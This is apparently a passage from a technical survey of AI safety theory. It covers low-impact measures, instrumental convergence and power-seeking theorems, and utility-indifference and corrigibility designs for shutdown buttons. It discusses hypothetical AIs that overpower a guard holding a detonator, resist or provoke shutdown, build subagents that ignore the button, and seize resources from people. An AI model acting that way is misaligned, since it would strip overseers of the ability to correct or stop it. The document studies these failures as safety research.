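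Armstrong later reached a similar view from experiments with image classifiers. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes images of one digit above another, labelled "zero" if both digits are zeros and "one" if both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could classify the images equally well by the upper left curve of a single zero, or by hundreds of other details. If it is also given unlabelled images with a zero above a one, the useful features are the top and bottom digits. If the images instead mix the left and right halves of digits, it should settle on different features.

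### Why the lamp passes

The measure detects staplips but not the lamp. Suppose the lamp matches X 99 per cent of the time. The fraction is then (0.99 / 0.01) / (0.01 / 0.99) = 9,801. This is very large, but its variance is zero because it doesn't change when somebody learns more about X or gets a better look at the lamp. Armstrong noted that a natural category, in his sense, can depend on X as long as the dependence is the same whatever the evidence. If the lamp always matched X, there would be a zero in the denominator, a case he set aside.

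A second condition deals with such variables. Switching between X and ¬X must not make any combination of values of the chosen variables more than 100 times as likely, or less than a hundredth as likely. A perfect lamp fails this test, but the 99 per cent lamp passes, because it is only 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 times as likely to be lit under X as under ¬X. The condition is better at excluding large sets of weak clues. If twenty independent gauges each have a reading that is 1.5 times as likely under X, the twenty readings together are about 3,300 times as likely, which is well over the limit.

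Armstrong also had to deal with blended categories. A category that means "staple" in nearly every case and "staplip" in a few has low variance, and he saw no principled way to decide how low the variance must be. He therefore required that a variable not break down into more natural ones, though he wasn't sure he had defined this correctly.

The limit of 100 excludes some goals that belong in V. Suppose a river has a 0.1 per cent chance of drying up if S(u) stays off and a 90 per cent chance if S(u) starts. The ratio is 900, so the limit excludes goals about the river because S(u) would probably dry it up. The rule of equal expectations had the same fault. Even an AI with a small effect on each variable would exceed the limit if the list of variables were long. If X makes one value of each of 1,000 independent variables 1 per cent more likely, the combination of those values becomes about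 21,000 times as likely.

Readers of the asteroid post found more cases. In its main example, one AI aims a laser horizontally and another vertically, and X is the event that the first one is on. A laser destroying the asteroid is evidence of correct vertical aim only if X happened. Armstrong agreed that this made "the asteroid is destroyed by a laser" unusable as a natural category, even though it sounds ordinary. He expected the AI to use "the asteroid hits the Earth", because good aim changes the odds of that only about tenfold. A reader objected that a hundredfold rise in the probability of nuclear war is hardly safe. One suggestion was to lower the limit to 2 and make an exception for the asteroid, but then the designer is again deciding case by case which effects count. Armstrong wrote that he was not sure the idea was sound.

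### Preferring simple goals

A designer might instead give less weight to complicated goals. Complexity is usually measured as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A simplicity prior halves a goal's weight for every extra bit. "Maximise staplips" has to specify X and the switch between products. If that takes 20 extra bits, the goal gets about a millionth of the weight of "maximise paperclips".

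However, length depends on the programming language. Switching languages can change a goal's complexity by no more than the fixed length of a translator between them, but that may well exceed the 20 bits at issue. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* considers a language that has an awkward function F(x, y) in place of multiplication. If F is x² − y², a programmer can recover the product xy as F((x + y)/2, (x − y)/2), and would then presumably forget about F. The paper treats the question of why multiplication fits the world better than F as a question about the world, which purely linguistic analysis cannot settle.

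Two other approaches tie naturalness to experience. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) represents experience as a string of symbols and looks for concepts that fit together with it without duplicating one another or adding anything new. *A visual guide to natural latents* describes a research programme in which a natural abstraction captures all and only the information that members of a class share. These ideas may explain why people have a word for tulips. They help less with X, because all the records come from one world. If X happens in that world, every staple in it is also a staplip, so the records fit both words equally well.

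The proposal also gives X an unusually short description. Armstrong assumed that S(u)'s code could point to X, so a goal written in the same code can refer to it in a few symbols. Proxies can be even simpler. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong discusses an AI trained on videos of happy people, and says that "videos of happy people" explains the training data better than "happy people" does. He describes human preferences as extremely complex. A limit on description length could therefore allow the lamp goal and exclude much of what people care about.

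### Breadth against purity

V can only be a small fraction of all possible goals, because almost every goal cares about X for its own sake. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) studies agents whose goals are drawn at random from all utility functions. Each goal gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1. If the outcomes include "70 paperclips with X" and "70 paperclips with ¬X", the chance that both get exactly the same number is zero. If the numbers are drawn evenly and independently, the average gap between them is a third of the scale.

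Such a slice is easy to generate. The designer describes outcomes without X, draws a random number for each description, and gives that number to both the X version and the ¬X version. The result is broad and is pure relative to the descriptions. But if the descriptions count staplips, every goal that depends on those counts has X built into it. And if the descriptions leave out rivers, no goal in V will depend on whether a river is dry.

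How much one bad goal matters depends on how the designer combines the results. In *Agents detecting agents counterfactual versus influence*, the September 2015 proposal, Armstrong suggested taking the largest effect that S(u) has on any goal in V, or a smoothed version of it. Suppose V holds 1,000 goals, and S(u) lowers the score on 999 of them by one point and on the one disguised goal by 100. The maximum is 100, so a harmless AI fails. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong had worried that such edge cases could dominate an average, and suggested a soft minimum, which gives most weight to the smallest effects. That would hide the effect on the disguised goal, but it would also hide a drained river if only five of the 1,000 goals were about rivers.

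Another check doesn't depend on the designer's vocabulary. *Detecting agents and subagents* describes an AI that confuses a detector by basing its behaviour on the exact positions of all the atoms in the solar system, which makes every atom important. Armstrong's answer was to imagine removing the AI and see whether the atoms still mattered. A designer of V could similarly imagine a dummy S(u) that starts on the same signal but has its output cable cut, while holding M(v)'s stock of staples and paperclips fixed. Switching the dummy on would not change the score of the paperclip goal, but it would change the scores of the lamp and staplip goals.

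Testing with the dummy does not detect disguised references that depend on what S(u) does. For example, a goal might reward staples if S(u) has delivered its first paperclip and paperclips otherwise. This goal passes the test because the dummy never delivers anything. With the real S(u), that one paperclip would determine whether M(v) should make staples or paperclips from all of its material.

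## Why agents with such goals still compete with the AI for resources

Suppose a designer has found and removed every disguised reference, so that V holds only goals like the plain paperclip goal. An M(v) with such a goal has nothing against S(u). It may still do better by getting rid of S(u), and the argument for this has four premises:

1. M(v) would score higher under v if it had more of some resource.
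2. The supply of that resource is limited, and a unit that one agent uses is lost to the other.
3. S(u) uses some of it.
4. M(v) can stop S(u) for less than the value of what it would recover.

M(v) is a maximiser, so if all four premises hold, it stops S(u) unless it has an even better option. The premises don't hold for everything an AI might use. For example, information doesn't run out, so M(v) loses nothing if S(u) only reads a public database that M(v) can read too. Timing also matters because M(v) can't recover material that S(u) has already used up.

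In the running example, S(u) uses 30 of the 100 units of material. If M(v) removes S(u) before it starts work, output rises from 70 to 100, so removal is worthwhile if it uses fewer than 30 units. If the attempt has a 50% chance of success, it must use fewer than 15 units to be worthwhile.

### Capped goals and gains from trade

Now suppose that v counts paperclips only up to 50. M(v) reaches 50 whether or not S(u) takes its 30 units, so M(v) gains nothing from extra material and has no reason to interfere. M(v) would lose only if S(u) used more than 50 units.

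A cap gives less protection when the future is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a flood will sweep away 40 units of M(v)'s material. If S(u) exists, M(v) has 70 units and a flood leaves it with 30, so its expected score is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48. If S(u) is gone, M(v) still has 60 units after a flood and scores 50 for certain. The difference is only two points, yet M(v) would give up almost 30 units to remove S(u), because it has no other use for its surplus. The cap makes S(u) less important to M(v) but does not reduce the amount of material M(v) would give up to remove it.

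S(u) may also be useful to M(v). Suppose S(u) supplies a tool that lets M(v) make 1.5 paperclips from each unit. M(v) then makes 70 × 1.5 = 105 paperclips, five more than it could make alone, so it prefers that S(u) exist. This holds only if the tool stops working without S(u), perhaps because only S(u) can repair it. If the tool keeps working without S(u), M(v) does best to accept it, remove S(u) and make 150 paperclips from all 100 units.

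| Case | Score with S(u) | Score after removing S(u) at no cost | When removal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| v counts every paperclip | 70 | 100 | Cost under 30 units |
| v stops counting at 50 | 50 | 50 | Never |
| v stops counting at 50, with a risk of flood | 48 | 50 | Cost under 30 units |
| The tool works only while S(u) runs | 105 | 100 | Never |
| The tool works without S(u) | 105 | 150 | Cost under 30 units |

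### The conflict from the AI's side

The four premises apply equally if the two agents are swapped. Suppose u counts staples, and S(u) turns its 30 units into staples. If M(v) removes S(u), there will be no staples, so S(u) has a reason to hide, to guard its material or to remove M(v) first, even though u does not mention M(v). If each agent uses 10 units to guard against the other, M(v) makes 60 paperclips and S(u) makes 20 staples. With a truce both could rely on, they would make 70 and 30.

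A limited S(u) has less reason to compete for resources. If it needs only 20 staples, it can give up 10 units and still meet its goal, but it needs the other 20 and a working factory.

M(v) almost certainly doesn't exist in Armstrong's proposal, so its conflict with S(u) is hypothetical. But S(u) shares a planet with people, and most of their goals also require matter and energy.

### Omohundro's chess robot

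The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the general argument before Armstrong did. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he warned against assuming that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. He expected goal-directed systems to improve and protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their designers took care to prevent it.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. So the robot takes rivals into account even though its goal is only about chess.

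The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims, including survival and resource acquisition, would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For M(v) the account is simple, because an act promotes v if it raises the expected value of v. The word's meaning is less clear for an AI that doesn't maximise anything.

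### Why indifference doesn't protect a region

An agent may interfere with things it doesn't care about. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model that shows why.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every time step the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. The action changes the region's state and may use up or produce resources. Doing nothing is always possible and needs no resources. Technology counts as a resource as well as matter and energy, since a machine can make new actions available. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the regions:

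U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total utility. It is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ has the same value in every state of that region. An indifferent agent may still act in region i, but only to get resources to use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources without using up, at any step, the resources the agent put in. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources. They illustrate the idea with solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate that energy back, but their formal definition doesn't allow even a temporary loss.

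The main theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i. Let B be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without using region i's resources. Suppose that some plan for the other regions yields more than B, that a cheap lunch in region i supplies the extra resources this plan needs, and that the cheap lunch uses only resources the plan leaves free. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from region i.

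Let c be the fixed amount that region i adds to the agent's utility in any state. A strategy that extracts nothing from the region scores at most B + c, while the strategy that extracts the resources and uses them elsewhere scores more than B + c. Since c is the same in both cases, the comparison depends only on the value of the resources elsewhere.

Suppose M(v)'s region holds 70 units of resources, the region where S(u) works holds 30, and v counts only the paperclips in M(v)'s region. Then B is 70, and M(v) can score 100 if it also uses the other 30 units. If it can collect those units in a way that counts as a cheap lunch, every optimal strategy takes some of them.

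A weaker theorem covers agents that have no use for the extra resources. If a cheap lunch in region i is compatible with an optimal strategy, then some optimal strategy extracts resources from the region, because doing so neither helps nor hinders the agent's goal. For example, when there is no risk of flood, the M(v) that stops counting at 50 has no reason either to take S(u)'s material or to leave it alone.

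A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the state of region i. Let Δ be the difference between the best and worst values it gives to states of that region. If the extra resources raise the score elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal strategy still extracts them. Suppose v gave 20 points for leaving S(u)'s region in good order. M(v) would strip the region anyway, because 30 extra paperclips are worth more. At 40 points, M(v) would leave the region as it is. An agent whose goal in V gives points for forests may protect an S(u) that happens to run among trees, but under A.6 the goal cannot give points for the survival of S(u) itself.

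Benson-Tilsen and Soares also work through a toy case, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, giving more weight to regions it cares about more.

Suppose the agent cares about a region containing 000 and is indifferent to another containing 101. If it leaves the second region alone, it can burn one of its own 0s and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns all three cells of the second region, it can turn 000 into 111 and score 3.

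When the agent does care about a region, it burns cells there or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 is left. People who lived in the region and liked some other arrangement of cells would be disappointed in both cases.

### Abundance, trade and breakdowns

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI can take resources from both space and the Earth. They are replying to writers who expect such AIs to leave people alone because space holds far more resources. Anyone who expects the AI to spare the Earth has to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would, since each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold about 10⁸ joules on average.

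Others expect AIs to trade with people, because trade is also useful for many goals. In the model, the agent trades as long as trade gets it more than force or other means would, so cooperation may end once the agent is strong enough to take what it wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect trade only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

The model has several acknowledged limits. It treats the agent as more or less omniscient and separate from its environment, so it can represent damage to the agent only crudely. Other agents appear only as parts of regions whose reactions the agent can predict. The model therefore fits an M(v) that overpowers a weak S(u), but is of little use for understanding a contest between equals.

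Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that these simplifications change the result. A real AI would depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that it understands only in part, and it might destroy something it needs. Neyer had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, where getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably proved very hard. He concluded that looking after the other agents nearby might be the AI's safest strategy. Richard Ngo granted in reply that this was a good argument against suddenly killing humans, but not against gradually replacing them through automation. The argument adds a risk to premise 4, but that risk shrinks as the AI learns to do without help.

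### An agent that gathers resources without wanting anything yet

Armstrong described an agent whose resources and goals are as separate as possible. In the simplest version, its goal depends on a future astronomical observation that it will make but cannot influence. The goal will be either to maximize v, the number of paperclips, or to maximize −v, which means having as few paperclips as possible, with equal probability.

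Until it makes the observation, the agent has no reason to make or destroy paperclips, because a new paperclip would add a point if its goal is v and subtract a point if its goal is −v. But it has a reason to collect material. Suppose that N paperclips already exist, and that making or destroying one takes one unit of material. With 100 units, the agent can later reach a score of N + 100 if its goal is v, or −(N − 100) = 100 − N if its goal is −v. The average is 100, whatever N is. With 70 units the average is only 70, so an S(u) that uses 30 units lowers this agent's average score by 30, the same amount by which it lowers the ordinary paperclip maximiser's score.

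This version still has a special interest in paperclips. If a committee set the world's number of paperclips, the agent would want very much to chair it, and it would care much less about the committee for staples. Armstrong therefore gave the agent a probability distribution P over many utility functions, with one condition:

P(u) = P(−u) for every utility function u

Here u can be any utility function, not only the goal of S(u). The expected utility of every fixed outcome is zero, because each u cancels against its opposite. The value of having choices doesn't cancel. If the agent's goal turns out to be u, it will pick the outcome with the highest u within its reach, and if it turns out to be −u, the outcome with the lowest. Together the two possibilities contribute

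P(u) × (highest reachable u − lowest reachable u)

to the value of its position. More resources can widen this gap, and as long as the agent is free to leave them unused, they can't narrow it. The agent therefore accumulates power over as many things as it can, in preparation for the day when it learns what to do with them.

In the same way, a liking for S(u) and an equal dislike of it cancel out. But the agent may later want S(u) to survive or want it gone, and it wants to keep both options open. So it might do better to capture S(u) and its material than to destroy them.

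The distribution P still affects what the agent collects. If P puts most of its weight on small variations of the paperclip goal, the agent will again want to chair the paperclip committee. Armstrong suggested giving simple goals more weight, but how simple a goal looks depends on the language used to describe it, which is how staplips came to look as simple as staples.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

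In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what most goals have in common. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The world is in one of finitely many states, the agent's action determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness, and each state gives a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the most discounted reward.

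They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over a range of reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

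In the paper's example, an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down for good. The right room has two cells where it can stay or move back and forth. The left room has one cell where it can stay and another that it must leave after each visit. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. Each cell in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. The left-room cell where the agent can stay has a power between these two, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

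These figures depend on the choice of random rewards, so Turner and colleagues proved a more general result about "most" reward functions. They take any reward function and consider all the ways of reshuffling its rewards among the states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates their two central theorems for the simpler case without randomness:

- If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, then the state with more futures has at least as much power under most reshufflings.
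- If two actions lead to regions that the agent cannot reach by any other action, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other's futures, then moving into the larger region is optimal at least as often.

The agent in the example can stay permanently in four places: the shutdown state, one cell on the left and two on the right. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, and the four rewards differ, a random reshuffling of the rewards puts the highest one on the shutdown state one time in four. Turner and Tadepalli proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the reshufflings of every reward function in this example. They add that perhaps only one in a million such functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

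The theorems concern optimal policies in a known environment, and Turner and colleagues left extending them to learned policies for future work. The theorems also concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1.

Almost every possible goal cares about X directly, so a theorem about most reward functions is mainly about goals outside V and may not hold for those in V. The counting should still work if the designer reshuffles rewards only among descriptions that leave out X, provided these descriptions contain enough information to predict what each action leads to.

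### From useful to worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that an agent will pursue resources because they would help it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but he is unlikely to try to become one because trying would take a lot of time and probably fail. An AI that only wants to bring its owner a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at its task if it stopped to acquire resources. Thorstad makes the same point about robbing a bank, which would get him money he could use but conflict with the value he places on fairness and the welfare of others.

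The resource argument doesn't contain this mistake, because Premise 4 already requires M(v) to weigh gains against losses. Armstrong's test requires even less, because the loss of 30 paperclips counts even if removing S(u) would take 40 units and M(v) decides to tolerate the loss.

Gallow also considered agents with random desires. He assigned a random value to each way the world might be and asked which acts such an agent would be more likely to choose than if it picked at random. He found biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later, but none towards survival or acquiring resources.

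This result and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's seem to contradict each other only because they rest on different assumptions about what agents care about. An agent with random desires about whole worlds is almost never indifferent to a region. It may love the region as it is, or hate having a mine there, and these preferences can outweigh the usefulness of the material, so Δ in the third theorem is usually large. A goal in V includes no such preferences about S(u), but it may include preferences about S(u)'s surroundings or about the methods M(v) would need to use. For example, an M(v) that valued clean rivers would not poison one to stop S(u).

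Thorstad objects to the counting in the power-seeking theorems. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Either most agents would go there, which gives designers an easy remedy, or they would see that all those states are much the same, in which case we can infer little about their behavior from the number of states in a diagram. The designer of V had the same problem with staplips, because the result depended on how somebody chose to describe the world.

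Thorstad also questions how much we can learn about an agent with one particular goal by considering reshuffled versions of it. Suppose a man gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Thorstad thinks a capable AI with reasonably good training likewise wouldn't end up with reshuffled values by accident. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. One answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act with real resources, but the objection is fair, because the theorems do not describe how training produces goals. The objection doesn't apply to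 M(v), because Armstrong stipulates its goal and its lack of restraint.

### When more power is a clear advantage

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept a small enough risk of disaster to reach it. Extra money, energy or computing power may come close to extending the set in this way, although Tarsney admits that supposing they help with every possible end requires a good deal of idealisation.

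Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict these choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second position lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that assigns utility 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other nine gets 1/9 from the first position and 1/4 from the second, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

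One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings. Each would give way if anyone asked for something else, so each has complete control over the pizza. Agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't defer to each other, as is the case for M(v) and S(u) when both need the same 30 units.

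We have the strongest reason to predict that an agent will seek power when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals make that position attractive unless the agent already expects to do very well or the attempt would greatly set back its goals. An M(v) that can fill all the space within its reach is such an agent. If an AI is instead surrounded by many rivals of similar strength, we can infer relatively little about what it will do from the usefulness of power.

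## Cancelling the AI's effect on a goal: utility indifference

M(v) conflicts with S(u) because it gets 30 fewer paperclips when S(u) exists. A designer could try to end the conflict by compensating M(v), adding enough utility to the worlds with S(u) that M(v) scores as well in them as in the worlds without it. This is the idea behind utility indifference, which Armstrong developed for a different purpose five years before the importance test.

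### The guard with the detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A guard sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the first hint that it is turning against people. This gives little protection, because a very intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard.

Now suppose the AI doesn't mind whether the explosives go off but is otherwise unchanged. Overpowering the guard is then an extra step that could go wrong and brings no benefit. If the AI ever turns against people, it will most likely leave the guard alone, so the guard can still press the button.

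The designer could get this result by giving an explosion the same utility as a successful takeover. But a designer who knew the utility of a takeover would do better to set that utility to zero. Armstrong wanted a method for goals too complicated for the designer to work out such utilities. His correction requires access to the utility function but not an understanding of which outcomes it favours.

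He ties the explosives to a chance event with two results, such as a quantum measurement. Write D for the result that sets off the explosives, which the designer makes very probable, and ¬D for the other. Now take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the measurement. E₁ is the group in which the result is D, and E₀ is the group in which it is ¬D. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the expected utilities within each group. For every world w in E₁, the corrected utility is

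u*(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

All other worlds keep their old utility. The average of u* over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), the same as the average over E₀. If D has probability p, the AI expects p × U(E₀) + (1 − p) × U(E₀) = U(E₀). This value doesn't depend on p, so the AI gains nothing by changing p.

Suppose the AI expects a utility of 80 if the explosives fail and 5 if they go off. The correction adds 75 to every world with an explosion. The AI still prefers some explosion worlds to others, since two worlds that had utilities of 0 and 10 now have 75 and 85.

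Each history needs its own correction. Suppose the AI has an even chance of having a backup copy elsewhere. It expects 80 if there is no explosion, while an explosion leaves it with 80 if it has a backup and 0 if it doesn't. A single correction for both cases would add 40 to every explosion, giving 120 with a backup and 40 without, which average 80. But if the AI then discovers that it has no backup, it compares 40 with 80 and has a reason to go after the guard again. Separate corrections of 0 with a backup and 80 without make an explosion worth 80 in both cases, so the discovery doesn't give the AI that reason.

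Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant and the AI can't predict the result. If the AI became certain of D, it would have to average over a set of impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. For the same reason, the explosives must have some chance of failing.

The corrected AI plans as if the explosives will fail, but it is no friendlier than before. If the guard can also telephone the power station, the AI still has a reason to keep the guard calm, because the correction covers only the explosives.

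### From the detonator to an off button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. In their model, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal goal, U_N, and a second goal, U_S, that rewards shutting down.

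A fixed reward for shutting down causes trouble. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, the agent has a reason to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. Soares and colleagues therefore calculate a separate correction for each possible first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

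If somebody presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(a). It expects E[U_N | no press; a] with or without a press, so it chooses its first action as a U_N maximiser would if it were sure that nobody would press the button. After a press, the agent shuts down, because f(a) is by then a constant and only U_S can affect its choice. The agent won't accept any loss in U_N to make a press more or less likely.

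Soares and colleagues wanted more than this. They wanted the agent to shut down when its shutdown button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause a press, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They found that the correction fails several of these requirements.

In one failure, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, which raises E[U_N | no press] to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

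The same reasoning leads an agent to take terrible gambles. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying 1,000. An ordinary agent expects to lose 0.9 and doesn't buy it. An agent that arranges to be shut down unless it wins values the ticket at 999. If it can't reach the shutdown button, it might commit to doing something destructive after a loss, so that the programmers press the button.

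Armstrong's 2010 formula blocks this plan if the draw comes before the measurement. The worlds in E₁ and E₀ share their history up to that point, so the ticket has lost in both, and the AI gets only the utility of having lost. But the formula relies on a chance event that the AI can't influence, and a programmer's decision to press a button isn't one. Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might help. The AI would consider what would happen if somebody changed the state of the button, without treating an unpressed button as evidence about the coin.

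*All the indifference designs*, a catalogue of these proposals, describes one such attempt. The designer adds a small chance that a button press has no effect, and the agent compares the presses that work with those that fail. This comparison is wrong because people who have just tried and failed to change an AI will behave differently from people who never wanted to. A better method, according to the catalogue, starts from a default probability of a press and cancels any change the agent's own actions make to it.

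Soares and colleagues considered a second failure harder to repair. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Leaving out the code that stops the machines when somebody presses the button gains 1 point under U_N, but loses 1,000 points under U_S if somebody presses it. The correction f(a) rises by 1,001, so the agent gains 1 point overall even after a press. It therefore won't give up anything to keep the button working, and for the same reason it may create subagents that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still makes the agent take bad gambles, as if it had false beliefs.

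The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives a system the utility it would expect on reaching the button. The system may still gain by avoiding the button, or by turning itself into a system without one. The paper suggests instead giving it the utility it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

### Five methods and a robot with wristbands

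In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) pointed out that an agent learning new values already has others, so it may try to manipulate the learning process. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) illustrate the problem with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people it takes for adults. Later it works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one.

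Half the customers are adults, and the robot's impression of their age is right two times in three. It loses a point if it asks for identification. Human staff check 1 per cent of the customers whose identification the robot hasn't checked, and the robot loses a point for each mistake they find. Its expected score per customer is about 0.50 points if it goes by appearance and 0.99 if it gives everybody a wristband, because the wristbands let it sell nearly everybody a drink.

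Armstrong and O'Rourke want the reward to depend on the wristband without giving the robot a reason to hand out more wristbands. They describe five methods for three aims: making rewards depend on events, making an agent act as if an event won't happen, and changing an agent's goal so that it neither resists nor seeks the change.

| Method | How it applies to the robot | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compound reward | The reward depends on events that the robot can't influence | The robot can influence who has a wristband |
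| Policy counterfactual | The reward depends on who would have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's identification | The actual wristbands no longer control the reward |
| Causal counterfactual | Drinks count only for customers whom the staff have checked | The designer needs a check that the robot can neither influence nor rule out |
| Effective disbelief | The reward is constant if the staff don't check, so the robot acts as if they always do | The robot will make absurd bets |
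| Seamless transition | On moving to the bar, the robot gets compensation that cancels any advantage from extra wristbands | The robot loses nothing by deleting the compensation |

An agent that acts as if an event is impossible is easy to exploit, because it will bet against that event at any odds. For example, the AI with the detonator would agree to hand over all its material if the explosives went off, in return for one paperclip if they didn't. Since the designer has made an explosion very likely, anybody who understood the correction could expect to collect. The AI behaves oddly only in bets on this one event, so choosing an obscure event would make exploitation less likely. But if someone did make such a bet, the material would still be gone after an explosion, when people might need it.

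Self-modification is the other weak point. In 2010 Armstrong treated the correction as a filter that a designer can apply to any goal, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. He expected an AI with a filtered goal to replace it only with another filtered goal, unless it had a special reason to drop the filter, such as a threat to blow up every AI that used one. He admitted that this was not guaranteed, because an AI might, for example, raise the value of turning against people in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

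Armstrong and O'Rourke say more directly that the compensation in their seamless transition "isn't stable", because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest leaving a small fraction of the new goal's value uncancelled, which should make the compensation more stable and probably wouldn't change the agent's behaviour.

### Compensating M(v)

Armstrong did not use this correction to define V, but the paperclip example shows how that would work. M(v) makes 100 paperclips without S(u) and 70 with it, so adding 30 to v whenever X holds makes the two scores equal. The designer would then have to decide whether to recalculate the 30 if S(u) behaves differently.

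| Material S(u) takes | Paperclips M(v) makes | Score with a recalculated correction | Score with a fixed correction of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 100 + 30 = 130 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 + 30 = 100 | 70 + 30 = 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 + 90 = 100 | 10 + 30 = 40 |

With a recalculated correction, the score is always 100, the same as without S(u). S(u) could take 90 or even all 100 units, and the designer would measure no effect. The correction satisfies E(v|X) = E(v|¬X) by hiding the losses the test is supposed to find.

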